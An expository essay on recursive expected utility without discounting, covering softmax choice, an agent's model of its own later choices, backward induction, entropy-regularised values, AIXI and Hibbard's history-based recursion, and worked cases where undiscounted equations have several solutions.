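# Recursive expected utility without discounting, and what an agent assumes about its own later choices

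## The decision problem and the parts of the definition

Recursive expected utility is a way of valuing actions in decision problems with more than one step. An action's value is its immediate utility plus the average utility of everything that follows. What follows depends partly on the agent's later choices, so computing the value requires an assumption about how the agent will make them. The idea belongs to the theory of sequential decisions, which economics, control engineering and artificial intelligence share. The theory's standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gave a compact version in which the agent's choices and expected utilities depend on each other.

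### A choice in two steps

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), has a running example in which a man called Bob leaves work hungry. He gets a utility of 3 from a meal at the vegetarian café, 2 from noodles and 1 from a donut, and he loses 0.1 utility for every step he walks. The original problem uses a grid of streets, but two steps are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose Bob is standing outside the noodle shop. He can eat there, or he can walk one block to a corner with the café on one side and a donut shop on the other, and eat at either.

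Eating noodles is worth 2, but the value of walking depends on what Bob chooses afterwards. If he chooses the café, walking is worth −0.1 + 3 = 2.9, which is more than the noodles. If he chooses the donut, it is worth −0.1 + 1 = 0.9, which is less. If he picks the café with probability p and the donut otherwise, walking is worth −0.1 + 3p + (1 − p) = 0.9 + 2p, so it is the better first step only when p is above 0.55. Bob therefore needs to know p before he can decide whether to set off, and p is a fact about him, not his surroundings.

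The textbook *Markov Decision Processes* opens with the same observation, that at each step the agent must consider how its current action affects the problems it will face later. The online book compares the situation to game theory, because Bob has to coordinate with another decision maker, himself one block later.

### States, actions and utilities

The state, written $s$, is the agent's situation, including everything that matters for the future. If the noodle shop closes at nine, the state must include the time as well as the place, because the agent's prospects at the same corner are different at half past eight and at ten. The programs in the online book therefore store the remaining time along with the agent's location. An action, written $a$, is something the agent can do in that state.

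The transition probabilities, $T(s, a)$, give the chance of reaching each possible next state when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Bob's are all 0 or 1, so if he walks to the corner he gets there. But in *MDPs and the Bellman Equation Intuitively Explained*, a traveller who sets out from Berkeley for San Francisco arrives with probability 0.95 and ends up in hospital with probability 0.05.

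Utility, $U(s, a)$, is the worth of taking action $a$ in state $s$, counted at that step only. For Bob, $U$(outside the noodle shop, walk) is −0.1. The café meal's utility of 3 is counted only when he eats, because including it in the walk's utility would count it twice. After any meal, Bob is in a terminal state, where the problem ends and he gains or loses nothing more.

When the world is uncertain, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. In a one-step example from the online book, a diner named Tom assigns utility −10 to a bad meal, 6 to a good one and 8 to a spectacular one. The Italian restaurant serves these with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which gives an expected utility of −2 + 3.6 + 1.6 = 3.2. The French restaurant serves them with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, which gives −0.5 + 5.4 + 0.4 = 5.3. Tom should choose the French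 restaurant, although the Italian one gives him four times the chance of a spectacular meal. In a problem with several steps, the expected utility $EU_s[a]$ is the utility of taking $a$ in $s$ plus the expected utility of everything that follows, which also depends on what the agent assumes about its own later choices.

### The choice function and the self-model

The remaining part of the definition is the choice function, $C$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Evans and his co-authors write $C(a; s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Much of the literature calls this function a policy.

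Unlike an everyday plan, which lists things to do, the choice function $C$ has an entry for every state, including states the agent will try to avoid. The online book gives the example of a hiker, Alice, who wants to reach a peak and can take either a short path above a steep hill or a long way round. On a dry day she takes the short path. When the ground is wet, she has a probability of 0.1 of slipping sideways at each step, so she takes the long one. She may still slip onto the short path, and her choice function already specifies what she would do there. Similarly, Bob never sees the corner if he eats noodles, but his reason for eating them depends on what he would have done there.

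The self-model is the choice function that the agent assumes it will follow later, whether or not it will. In Bob's case it is the number p that he uses when he values the walk. The self-model can be wrong. For example, a man may be sure that he will order the salad and then buy a donut every time. When Evans and colleagues define their basic agent, they use $C$ both for how the agent chooses and for its forecast of how it will choose, and remark that expected future utility depends on "what the agent assumes about how it will make future choices." One letter is enough as long as the forecast is right, but much of the interest of the definition lies in cases where the forecast is wrong.

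### Utility without discounting

Discounting means giving later utility less weight than earlier utility. In the exponential form, utility that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ times its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. This has been the standard model in economics since work by Frank Ramsey in 1928 and Paul Samuelson in 1937, according to Crawford (2012), in *Behavioural Economics*, a set of Oxford lecture slides. Crawford points out what the exponential form implies. Someone who prefers 10 units of utility now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 units in 25 weeks to 15 in 26 weeks, because the second comparison is the first one with both sides multiplied by the same number. (Either preference requires a weekly $\gamma$ below two thirds, which is very impatient.)

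The usual case for discounting is partly arithmetical. Some problems have no natural last step. The online book mentions a traveller trying to get home, who has no obvious time limit, and a person saving for the long term. If such a problem pays one unit at every step for ever, the undiscounted total is infinite, and an agent cannot use totals to rank two actions that both lead to infinite ones. With $\gamma$ = 0.9 the same stream adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The IEEE reference article *Markov decision processes* adds that discounting guarantees that the equation for the best attainable values has exactly one solution.

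Discounting also has a descriptive case, since people often want good things sooner and care less about distant events. According to the online book, exponential discounting "might also be an accurate model" of the time preference of some rational agents. The arithmetical argument should carry less weight than it usually does when the question is what rationality requires, because it gives the modeller a good reason to discount but doesn't give the agent one.

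An agent that does not discount has $\gamma$ = 1, so a unit of utility counts the same for it at the first step as at the thousandth. It can still care about time, since waiting may itself lower its utility. Bob does not discount, but he loses 0.1 utility for each block he walks, so he would walk up to nine blocks to the café and be indifferent at ten. If taking longer did not lower his utility and he had no deadline, he would be indifferent between dinner tonight and dinner next month.

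A penalty per step and a discount can look alike over short distances, but the penalty subtracts a fixed amount at each step, while the discount removes a percentage. Suppose a meal worth 300 is a hundred blocks away. For Bob, the walk subtracts 10 in total, so he values the trip at 290 and goes. Another diner has no penalty for walking but discounts by 5 per cent per block. He values the same meal at 300 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 1.8, so he stays for the noodles. Without discounting, all of the agent's impatience therefore has to be written into $U$, where anyone can see it and argue about it.

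Evans and colleagues first define the agent without discounting, then add hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies utility at delay $d$ by 1/(1 + $kd$). Setting $k$ = 0 gives the undiscounted agent again, which weighs every step equally.

### What "perfectly rational" means

Here, a perfectly rational agent is one that knows the decision problem fully and always takes an action with the highest expected utility. It knows the state, the transition probabilities and the utilities, but not how chance events will turn out. Alice doesn't know whether she will slip at the next step, but she knows that the probability is 0.1 and plans for it. The definition also doesn't restrict what the agent wants. If Bob gave donuts a utility of 5, he would eat more of them and be just as rational.

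The 2016 paper needs some care on this point. It introduces its first agent under the heading "Optimal agent: full knowledge, no discounting", and then lets that agent choose by softmax, like every other agent in the paper:

$$C(a; s) \propto e^{\alpha \, EU_s[a]}$$

The agent takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of $\alpha$ times the action's expected utility. The factor $\alpha$ is called the noise parameter, although a higher value means less noise. When there are two actions, the odds of $a$ over $b$ are $e^{\alpha (EU_s[a] - EU_s[b])}$, so only the difference between their expected utilities matters. At $\alpha = 0$, the odds are even and the agent chooses at random. As $\alpha$ grows, the agent becomes more likely to take the better action, and perfect maximisation is the limit as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. If two actions tie for best, softmax gives them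 equal probability even in the limit, which is consistent with perfect rationality because a perfectly rational agent may take either.

So for any finite $\alpha$ the paper's "optimal" agent sometimes takes the worse action. The calculation for Bob's two steps shows how much difference this makes. It assumes that he chooses by softmax at both steps and, at the first, correctly predicts how noisy his second choice will be.

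| α | Probability of choosing the café at the corner | Expected utility of walking (noodles: 2) | Probability of walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 2.36 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 2.90 | 0.99 |
| limit | 1 | 2.90 | 1 |

Noise makes Bob's first step erratic. It also lowers the value of walking, because he allows for the chance that he will end up with a donut. At $\alpha$ = 1 that chance is 12 per cent, which takes about 0.24 off the 2.9. Below an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.1, he is so unreliable at the corner that noodles are the better choice. This Bob has a true self-model but is still not perfectly rational. A Bob who maximises without noise but wrongly believes that he will give in to the donut has the opposite problem. He values the walk at 0.9 and settles for noodles. A perfectly rational agent must be free of both faults, though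 the second is easy to forget because the word "maximise" brings only the first to mind.

The value of $\alpha$ is meaningful only once the units of utility are fixed, since doubling all the utilities has the same effect on choice as doubling $\alpha$. A softmax agent therefore errs mostly when its errors lose little utility. The online book compares it to a person who takes inefficient routes when little is at stake but "pulls themself together" when the stakes are high. Even with some noise in her choices, Alice almost never steps off the path above the hill on a dry day, because falling would be so much worse than anything else she could do.

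Softmax noise also differs from the chance in $T$. The noise is part of how Alice chooses, while the chance, which here comes from wet ground, is part of the problem she faces. A perfectly rational hiker would have no such noise in her choices, but she would still plan around the wet ground.

The online book uses softmax even for an agent that is supposed to be optimal, because its goal is to learn people's preferences from their choices, and people do not always choose what is best for them. A model that gives every mistake a probability of zero fails at the first mistake in the data. Softmax is a simple way around this, and psychologists have tested it on human choices. The book sets $\alpha$ to 100 or 1,000 to get an agent that is optimal for practical purposes.

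### Where the definition came from

The mathematics is from the 1950s, when Richard Bellman, who named dynamic programming, showed how to break a long decision problem into a chain of short ones, each of which takes the value of the next as an input. His principle of optimality, as he published it in 1957, is that whatever the first decision was, the later decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that the first one led to. The planner's assumption that every later choice will be optimal amounts to a self-model, though Bellman didn't use that term.

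The economist Robert Strotz had already questioned that assumption in 1955, when he asked whether a person who makes the best plan today will still follow it tomorrow. A person who discounts the future in certain ways will not follow it.

Evans and colleagues drew on both lines of work to infer what people value from their behavior. Their example is a person who smokes every day and wishes to quit. An observer who treats each cigarette as evidence of a preference, allowing only for random error, will misjudge what this person wants, and more observations will not help. Evans and colleagues therefore wanted models of agents that err in specific, predictable ways, through false beliefs or temptations they failed to foresee. They started with the undiscounted agent with full knowledge, which they noted is the ordinary agent of MDP theory, and described it in two equations before moving on to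 the agents that interested them more.

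## Writing the recursion and solving it backwards

Evans and colleagues describe the undiscounted agent with full knowledge in two equations:

$$C(a; s) \propto e^{\alpha \, EU_s[a]}$$

$$EU_s[a] = U(s, a) + \mathbb{E}_{s', a'}\big[EU_{s'}[a']\big], \qquad s' \sim T(s, a), \quad a' \sim C(s')$$

The first is the softmax rule again. The ∝ sign leaves out the divisor that makes the probabilities add up to 1, which is the sum of the exponentials for all the actions in $s$.

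The second puts the definition of expected utility into symbols. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from", so the next state $s'$ comes from the transition probabilities and the next action $a'$ from the choice function. With $T(s'; s, a)$ for the probability of reaching $s'$, the same equation in sums is

$$EU_s[a] = U(s, a) + \sum_{s'} T(s'; s, a) \sum_{a'} C(a'; s')\, EU_{s'}[a']$$

The outer sum is a weighted average over the states the agent might find itself in, and the inner sum is a weighted average over the actions it might take there. The calculation therefore treats the agent's own later choice as an event with a probability, just as it treats the weather.

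Each equation needs the other, because expected utility appears in the formula for $C$ and $C$ in the formula for expected utility. Present and later choices depend on each other too: as the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* points out, what an agent will do later depends on what it does now and what it observes in between. This looks circular, but the $C$ on the right-hand side concerns the next state, which is one step nearer the end. If the problem is sure to end within some fixed number of steps, repeated substitution eventually reaches a terminal state, where expected utility is 0. (Problems that may never end need a separate check.)

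### The definition as a program

The 2016 paper also gives the definition as a short program in WebPPL, a language for writing probabilistic models as code. Without the parts that handle discounting, and in plainer notation, it comes to this:

```
agent(state):
    for each action:
        weight[action] = exp(alpha * expUtility(state, action))
    return each weight divided by the sum of the weights

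expUtility(state, action):
    if state is terminal: return 0
    return utility(state, action)
         + average of expUtility(nextState, nextAction)
             with nextState  from transition(state, action)
             and  nextAction from agent(nextState)
```

In the original, the first function instead picks an action uniformly at random and then adds α times the action's expected utility to the logarithm of its weight. This multiplies the weight by the exponential of that amount, so the result is again softmax.

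The printed equations have no equivalent of the line that returns 0 at a terminal state, but without it the program would never finish. The online book illustrates the problem with Alice and Bob, who have lost their phones and want to end up in the same bar. Alice's choice depends on a model of Bob, whose choice depends on a model of Alice. Nothing in the situation ends this regress, so the code needs a counter that stops it at some depth, such as ten rounds. A sequential decision problem with a last step needs no such counter, because every call moves forward in time.

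The book's program for noughts and crosses has the same two-function structure. One function chooses a move by softmax, with utilities of 10 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The other plays the game forward to its end, calling the first for each move as the opponent and the player take turns. The code treats the two almost the same way. It passes along the name of whoever is to move and includes that player's forecast choice in the average. So a forecast of anyone's behavior, not only the agent's own, can take the place of $C$ in the second equation.

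### A choice between 6 now and 10 later

A problem with two choices and no chance events illustrates both equations. An agent can Stop, which gives 6 and ends the problem, or Go, which gives 0 and leads to a second choice. At the second choice, it can Take, which gives 10, or Leave, which gives 0, and either option ends the problem.

To find the agent's first choice, the program needs the expected utilities of Stop and Go. Stop is easy: 6 now and nothing afterwards. For Go, the program must first work out how the agent will choose at the second step, and for that it needs the values of Take and Leave. Both of these end the problem, so they are 10 and 0. The probability of Take is therefore

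$$p = \frac{e^{10\alpha}}{e^{10\alpha} + 1}$$

and the expected utility of Go is 0 + 10p + 0 × (1 − p) = 10p. The calls run forward through the problem, and the answers come back from the end, the last choice first. This order of solution is backward induction.

A perfect maximiser will certainly Take, so it values Go at 10 and goes. An agent that maximises now but expects to choose at random later has p = 0.5, so it values Go at 5 and stops. The two agents face the same problem with the same utilities and differ only in what they assume about the second choice. The break-even point is p = 0.6, where Go is worth 6.

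For a softmax agent that predicts its own noise correctly, the odds of Take over Leave are $e^{10\alpha}$. The break-even probability of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5, so the break-even noise parameter is α = ln(1.5)/10, about 0.0405. At that value the agent is so noisy that it picks 0 over 10 two times in five, and any less noisy agent should rank Go first.

When choice is noisy, however, the agent does not always take the action it ranks first. At α = 0 it computes 5 for Go and 6 for Stop, but it still goes half the time because the same α governs its first choice. For values of α between 0 and 0.0405 it ranks Stop higher, but its probability of going never drops below 49.7 per cent. An agent that reliably stops because it expects to be random later must therefore have less noise in its current choice than in its forecast of later choices. The two equations cannot describe such an agent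 while $C$ stands for both the choice and the forecast.

### Perfect maximisation and fixed choice functions

Two standard equations of decision theory come out of the definition as special cases. It helps to write $V(s)$ for the value of a state, the average of the expected utilities of its actions, weighted by the probabilities with which the agent takes them:

$$V(s) = \sum_a C(a; s)\, EU_s[a]$$

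The second equation then becomes $EU_s[a] = U(s, a) + \sum_{s'} T(s'; s, a) V(s')$.

Now let α go to infinity. The choice function puts all its weight on the best action, so the average over actions turns into a maximum:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ U(s, a) + \sum_{s'} T(s'; s, a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

This is the Bellman optimality equation without a discount factor. Ties don't change the value, since averaging equal numbers gives the same number. The choice function no longer appears in the equation, but the maximum inside $V^*(s')$ still reflects the self-model implicit in Bellman's principle of optimality, in which the agent expects to choose optimally later.

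A bound on the agent's loss shows how large α must be for the limit to be a good approximation. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* that averaging by softmax over $n$ actions falls short of the maximum by at most $\log(n)/\alpha$ at a single step. Without discounting, these shortfalls can add up, so over $m$ choices the noisy agent loses at most $m \log(n)/\alpha$ compared with a perfect one. For the two choices in the example, α = 100 keeps the loss below 0.014. The bound is loose at α = 1, where it allows a loss of 1.39 but the agent's expected total is about 9.93 out of 10, a loss of 0.07.

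The other special case drops the softmax rule altogether. Hold $C$ fixed at any choice function, good or bad, and compute what follows from it:

$$V^C(s) = \sum_a C(a; s) \Big[ U(s, a) + \sum_{s'} T(s'; s, a)\, V^C(s') \Big]$$

This is the policy evaluation equation. If an agent will Take with probability 0.3, out of habit or under orders, the equation gives Go a value of 3, whether or not that behavior is sensible. The equation is mathematically simpler than the optimality equation because the unknown values appear only in sums with fixed weights, which makes it a set of linear equations.

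The 2016 definition combines features of both. Like policy evaluation, it averages over the agent's future actions, but the probabilities in the average depend on the values the agent is computing. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn values by trial and error, arrived at the same combination. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, show that the softmax average is the target of a learning rule called expected SARSA when the learner chooses by softmax. Expected SARSA values the next state by averaging over the actions the learner would take there, as the inner sum in the second equation does. Their version includes a discount factor.

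### Why choosing step by step loses nothing

An agent that follows the recursion doesn't plan the whole problem in advance. It picks one action, sees where it ends up, and picks again. Backward induction shows that it still won't miss a plan that is good only if carried out in full, provided that the problem has a last step, the agent's utilities stay the same, and it predicts its later choices accurately.

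A plan, here, may be anything that fixes the agent's behavior in advance, including what it would do after each chance event. Suppose that at most $n$ choices remain. Let $W_n^{\pi}(s)$ be the expected total that a plan $\pi$ yields from state $s$. Let $V_n(s)$ be the value that the recursion gives a maximiser, so that

$$V_0(s) = 0, \qquad V_n(s) = \max_a \Big[ U(s, a) + \sum_{s'} T(s'; s, a)\, V_{n-1}(s') \Big]$$

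The claim is that no plan yields more than $V_n(s)$, and that the step-by-step agent gets exactly $V_n(s)$.

With no choices left, both totals are 0 and the claim is true. Suppose it is true with $n - 1$ choices left, and consider any plan with $n$ left. The plan begins with some action $a$, which brings $U(s, a)$ and leads to some state $s'$. The rest of the plan is then itself a plan with $n - 1$ choices left, so it yields at most $V_{n-1}(s')$. Hence

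$$W_n^{\pi}(s) \;\le\; U(s, a) + \sum_{s'} T(s'; s, a)\, V_{n-1}(s') \;\le\; V_n(s)$$

The last step holds because $V_n(s)$ is the maximum over all first actions, including $a$. If a coin toss determines the plan's first action, the plan's yield is an average of such numbers, which can't exceed the largest of them. The step-by-step agent takes the first action that achieves the maximum. By assumption, it then collects $V_{n-1}(s')$ from the next state $s'$, so its total is exactly $V_n(s)$. The claim therefore holds for $n$ choices if it holds for $n - 1$, and so for any finite number.

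The example has three plans: Stop, worth 6; Go then Leave, worth 0; and Go then Take, worth 10. The step-by-step agent settles on Take at the second choice and Go at the first, and gets 10.

The proof requires a last step because the argument starts there. It also requires accurate prediction because the agent's first choice relies on $V_{n-1}(s')$, which must be what the agent will actually collect. A maximiser who wrongly expects to choose at random later stops at 6 when it could have had 10. An agent who wrongly expects to maximise later, but will actually toss a coin, goes and gets 5 on average when it could have had 6 by stopping.

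Constant utilities matter for a similar reason. If the agent came to prefer Leave once it had gone, going and taking would still be the best plan by its original utilities, but the agent would not carry it out if it chose step by step. The proof also relies on the total being a sum, because whatever the agent has already collected is then a constant that doesn't affect which later action is best.

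Backward induction also takes far less computation than comparing every plan. In a problem with 10 places, two actions in each and 30 steps, a complete plan specifies an action for each place at each step, 300 in all, so there are $2^{300}$ plans, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Backward induction needs only 600 action values, two for each place at each step. The program above doesn't make this saving, because it recomputes a state's value every time a path reaches it, and two actions at each of 30 steps give over a billion paths. The online book fixes this with caching, where the program stores each value the first time it computes it and looks it up after that.

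### Averaging over noise and rewarding it

A noisy agent can still do worse than the best plan, because the softmax agent correctly forecasts its own errors but still makes them. Many papers on learning agents use the same softmax formula for choice but assign a different value to the states in which the agent chooses, and the two approaches are easy to confuse.

That literature adds a bonus to utility. At each step the agent receives, besides $U(s, a)$, an amount $H/\alpha$, where

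$$H = -\sum_a C(a; s) \log C(a; s)$$

is the entropy of its choice, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Entropy is 0 if the agent is certain to take one particular action, and log $n$ if it is equally likely to take any of $n$. Under such a scheme, in the words of *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026), "the agent is rewarded for randomizing." Softmax then has another meaning. It is the choice rule that maximises expected utility plus bonus, so an agent that follows it is making no mistakes at all by the lights of its enlarged objective. The value of a state is

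$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \log \sum_a e^{\alpha \, EU_s[a]}$$

known as the log-sum-exp, where $EU_s[a]$ now includes any later bonuses. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the resulting recursion the soft Bellman optimality equation. It has the log-sum-exp where the ordinary equation has the maximum, and it turns into the ordinary equation as α grows.

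For large α the two kinds of softmax agent are therefore indistinguishable, but for small α they differ widely. The softmax average never exceeds the value of the best action, and the log-sum-exp never falls below it. In the example, they compare as follows.

| α | Probability of Take at the second choice (same for both) | Go by softmax average | Probability of Go | Go by log-sum-exp | Probability of Go with the bonus |
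|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.50 | grows without limit | 0.67 |
| 0.0405 | 0.60 | 6.00 | 0.50 | 22.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 7.31 | 0.53 | 13.13 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 9.93 | 0.88 | 10.01 | 0.88 |
| 1 | over 0.99 | 10.00 | 0.98 | 10.00 | 0.98 |

At the break-even point, the averaging agent is indifferent between Stop and Go. The agent with the bonus values Go at 22.6, of which 6 is expected utility and 16.6 is the bonus for unpredictability, even though no outcome in the problem has a utility above 10. The agent with the bonus doesn't rank Stop first at any α, because the log-sum-exp of the second choice is always above 10.

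When α is near 0, utilities hardly matter, and the agent with the bonus chooses about evenly among complete courses of action. Two of these begin with Go and one with Stop, which explains the two-thirds in the top row. This agent therefore values having more options, even worthless ones. Suppose that the second choice offered one action worth 10 and 99 worth 0. With α = 0.1, the averaging agent would value Go at 0.27, because it would almost certainly pick an action worth 0, whereas the agent with the bonus would value Go at 46.2.

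The averaging agent also has an oddity, in that improving the worse option can lower the value it assigns to a choice. At α = 0.5 it values the choice between 10 and 0 at 9.93. If the worse option rises from 0 to 6, the value falls to 9.52, because 6 is close enough to 10 for the agent to choose it by mistake fairly often. The log-sum-exp value rises from 10.01 to 10.25. The averaging agent's answer is the right one as an account of someone who errs, since a tempting second-best option can leave such a person worse off.

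Asadi and Littman proposed a variant called mellowmax, which divides the sum inside the logarithm by the number of actions. This removes the premium for having many options and keeps the result between the plain average and the maximum. However, mellowmax can be slow to approach the maximum. At α = 0.5, Go's value is 8.63 under mellowmax and 9.93 under the softmax average. This is consistent with the finding in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) that the softmax average approaches the maximum faster.

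Which of these to use depends on what the softmax formula is supposed to represent. Researchers who train machines use the entropy bonus because it encourages exploration and makes behavior vary smoothly, and they are free to choose the training objective. Pan and colleagues point out that the resulting values are biased away from those of the original problem. If α stands for a person's mistakes, the bonus is inappropriate, since a person who orders the wrong meal by accident gains nothing from having been hard to predict. The 2016 definition takes the average, so its $EU_s[a]$ is the utility the noisy agent can actually expect, measured by its own utility function.

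### Histories in place of states

The recursion so far assumes that the agent knows a state containing everything relevant to the future. An agent that doesn't know what sort of world it is in has no such state, only its history, which is the sequence of its actions and observations up to now. But the history can serve as the state, because it contains everything the agent knows about its situation. Two different histories then count as two different states.

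AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent in an unknown environment, has this form. Write $x_i$ for the observation at step $i$, $r_i$ for the reward that it contains, and $m$ for the last step. At step $k$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \,(r_k + \cdots + r_m)\; \xi(x_{k:m} \mid \text{history}, a_{k:m})$$

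Here ξ is the probability of the coming observations, given the history and the actions. AIXI derives it from all the computer programs that could have produced the observations so far, halving a program's weight for each additional bit of length. The formula is the undiscounted recursion written out in full, with perfect maximisation. Each sum averages over what the world may do, and each maximum after the first is a forecast that the agent will take the best action at that point. In the Stop-or-Go problem, the agent knows the environment for certain, so every sum has a single term and the formula reduces to the larger of 6 and max(10, 0).

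Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, writes the same alternation as a recursion on histories. With $h$ for a history, $ha$ for that history followed by action $a$, and $hao$ for the same followed by observation $o$, the equations are

$$v(h) = u(h) + \gamma \max_a v(ha), \qquad v(ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao)$$

The function ρ gives the probability of an observation, and $v$ is 0 for any history longer than some large number of steps $T$. Hibbard requires the discount factor γ to be less than 1. Because the recursion stops at $T$, it also works with γ = 1, which gives the undiscounted agent.

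Hibbard assigns histories utilities between 0 and 1, so the example's payoffs become 0.6 for a history that ends in Stop, 1 for one that ends in Take, and 0 for the others. Stop is worth 0.6 and Go is worth γ, so the agent chooses Go when γ = 1 and Stop when γ is below 0.6. The break-even probability of Take is also 0.6, because discounting and self-doubt both multiply the later payoff by a number less than 1. An observer who saw only the first choice could not tell whether the agent discounted the future or doubted that it would later choose Take.

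Utilities assigned to whole histories can depend on the past in any way. A diner may like noodles less today because they ate them yesterday, and the history already includes yesterday's meal, so it doesn't have to be added to the state. The proof by backward induction carries over unchanged, because a history grows one step at a time and ends at $T$.

Solving the recursion takes a lot of computation. No history ever repeats, so caching earlier answers doesn't help, and with two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are over a million histories after ten steps. Hibbard therefore treats the recursion as something a real agent can only approximate. He also raises a problem with the maximum itself. An agent may be able to increase its own computing power, and its later choices will then come from better calculations than it can make now. It can't simulate those calculations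 to predict the choices, because it would need the greater power to do so.

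## Checking that the recursion has an answer without discounting

Hibbard's recursion and AIXI's formula both work without a discount because they stop after a fixed number of steps. Whenever a problem is certain to end within a fixed number of steps, backward induction gives every state exactly one value.

The recursion can have exactly one solution even without a fixed limit on the number of steps. It is enough that the problem has finitely many states and that every choice function eventually reaches the end with probability 1. This also covers discounted problems. An agent with γ = 0.9 ranks its actions just as an undiscounted agent would if every step had a 10 per cent chance of ending the problem, since both multiply a unit of utility $t$ steps away by $0.9^t$. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) uses this correspondence to treat the standard convergence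 results for discounted problems as a special case of results for undiscounted problems that end.

With infinitely many states, even a problem that is sure to end can have spurious solutions. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas, 2017) gives an example in which the agent has no choices to make and never gains or loses anything, so every state is worth 0. In one version, the state is a number $x$. At each step the problem ends with probability ½, and otherwise $x$ doubles, so the problem lasts two steps on average. But $V(x) = x$ also satisfies the recursion, because $x = ½ \times 0 + ½ \times 2x$. This solution values each state as if a reward were still to come, with the reward doubling at each step as the probability of getting that far halves, but the agent never receives any reward.

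### Problems that may never end

Without discounting, the total reward in an endless problem can be infinite or undefined. An agent can't use totals to prefer a job that pays 2 units per step forever to one that pays 1, because both totals are infinite. A job that alternately pays 1 unit and charges 1 has no total, because the running total switches between 1 and 0 forever.

Uncertainty about the world can make even the value of a single plan undefined. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, considered an agent that, like AIXI, gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could produce. He showed that if the agent's utility function is unbounded, in a sense that a program can verify, no policy has a finite expected utility. His proof constructs a series of environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so infinitely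 many terms of the expected utility are at least 1 and the sum does not converge.

Finite totals don't guarantee a best policy either. Suppose the agent may stop at any step, and that stopping at step $n$ pays $1 - 1/n$. Step 10 pays 0.9 and step 100 pays 0.99, so whichever step the agent picks, the next one pays more. It can get as close to 1 as it likes, but never stopping pays 0. If it assigns the value 1 to every state, it satisfies the recursion

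$$V(n) = \max\Big(1 - \frac{1}{n},\; V(n+1)\Big)$$

and then waits at every step, because $1 - 1/n$ is less than 1. It ends up with nothing. A correct self-model doesn't rescue it. If it will stop at some later step, it does better to wait now. If it will never stop, it does better to stop now, at any step after the first. No choice function fits both conditions at every step, so an agent that maximises and also predicts itself correctly can't exist in this problem.

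The remaining difficulty is that one equation can have many solutions. In the simplest case, the agent has a single action that gives 0 and leaves everything as it was. The value must then satisfy $V = V$, which every number does. Two slightly more complicated problems show how this affects an agent's choices.

### The button

An agent can press a button, which gives 1 and ends the problem, or wait, which gives 0 and leaves the agent where it was. It gets 1 if it ever presses and 0 if it never does. The Bellman optimality equation is

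$$V = \max(1, V)$$

and it holds for every $V$ of at least 1. An agent that settled on $V = 7$ would value waiting at 7 and pressing at 1, and would wait for ever for utility that the problem doesn't contain.

The correct value is 1, but even an agent that uses it may never press. If it is sure that it will press later, it values waiting at 1, the same as pressing. A maximiser may take either of two tied actions, so it may wait. It then faces the same choice, with the same confidence, and may wait again. If it waits for ever, every choice is permissible given its forecast, but its total is 0.

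The forecast is false. If the agent foresaw that it would never press, it would value waiting at 0 and press at once. But it can never discover its mistake by observation, because a press could still follow any number of steps without one.

With a discount, the equation becomes $V = \max(1, \gamma V)$. The maximum can't be $\gamma V$, because $V = \gamma V$ would require $V = 0$, which is less than 1. So $V$ is 1, waiting is worth at most $\gamma$, and the agent presses immediately, even if $\gamma$ is 0.999999.

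### The payment

Now suppose the agent can pay 1 and end the problem, or wait for 0. It might have received a demand for money that nobody will ever enforce. It loses 1 if it ever pays and nothing if it never does, so it should wait for ever. The equation is

$$V = \max(-1, V)$$

which holds for every $V$ of at least −1.

A correct self-model doesn't help here. An agent that knows it will pay at the next step values waiting at −1, the same as paying now, so it may as well pay now. If it pays whenever it has the chance, its forecast is true and each choice is the best available given that forecast, yet it loses 1 unnecessarily. It can avoid the loss only by changing all of its choices, because if it changed just one, it would pay the same amount at the next step.

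The proof that choosing step by step loses nothing doesn't apply, because this problem has no last step. A discount again removes the tie between taking the −1 now and waiting to take it later. In $V = \max(-1, \gamma V)$, the value −1 no longer works, because waiting would be worth −γ, which is better. The only solution is 0. A discounting agent that expects to take the −1 tomorrow waits today, then waits again tomorrow for the same reason, so its forecast can stay correct only if it expects never to take the −1.

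### Why the two problems fail differently

The mathematicians David Blackwell and Ralph Strauch worked out the general theory in the 1960s. Blackwell studied what he called positive problems, in which no step has a utility below 0, and Strauch studied negative problems, in which no step has a utility above 0. In either kind of problem, the running total can move in only one direction, so every plan has a definite total, though it may be infinite.

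In a positive problem, such as the button problem, the correct value is the smallest nonnegative solution of the optimality equation, which is 1 for the button. In a negative problem, such as the payment problem, it is the largest nonpositive solution, which is 0 for the payment. Bertsekas traces the result for negative problems to Strauch and states it in terms of costs, so the correct cost is the smallest nonnegative solution.

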